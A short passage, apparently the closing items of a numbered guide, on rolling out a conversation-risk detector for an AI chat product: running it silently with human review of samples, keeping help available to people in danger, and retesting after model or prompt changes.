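10. **Run the detector silently first.** For a few weeks, record its alarms without acting on them, have people read a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, and make sure that anyone in danger still gets help.
11. **Repeat the tests after every change.** A new model, system prompt or memory feature can make the old threshold useless.
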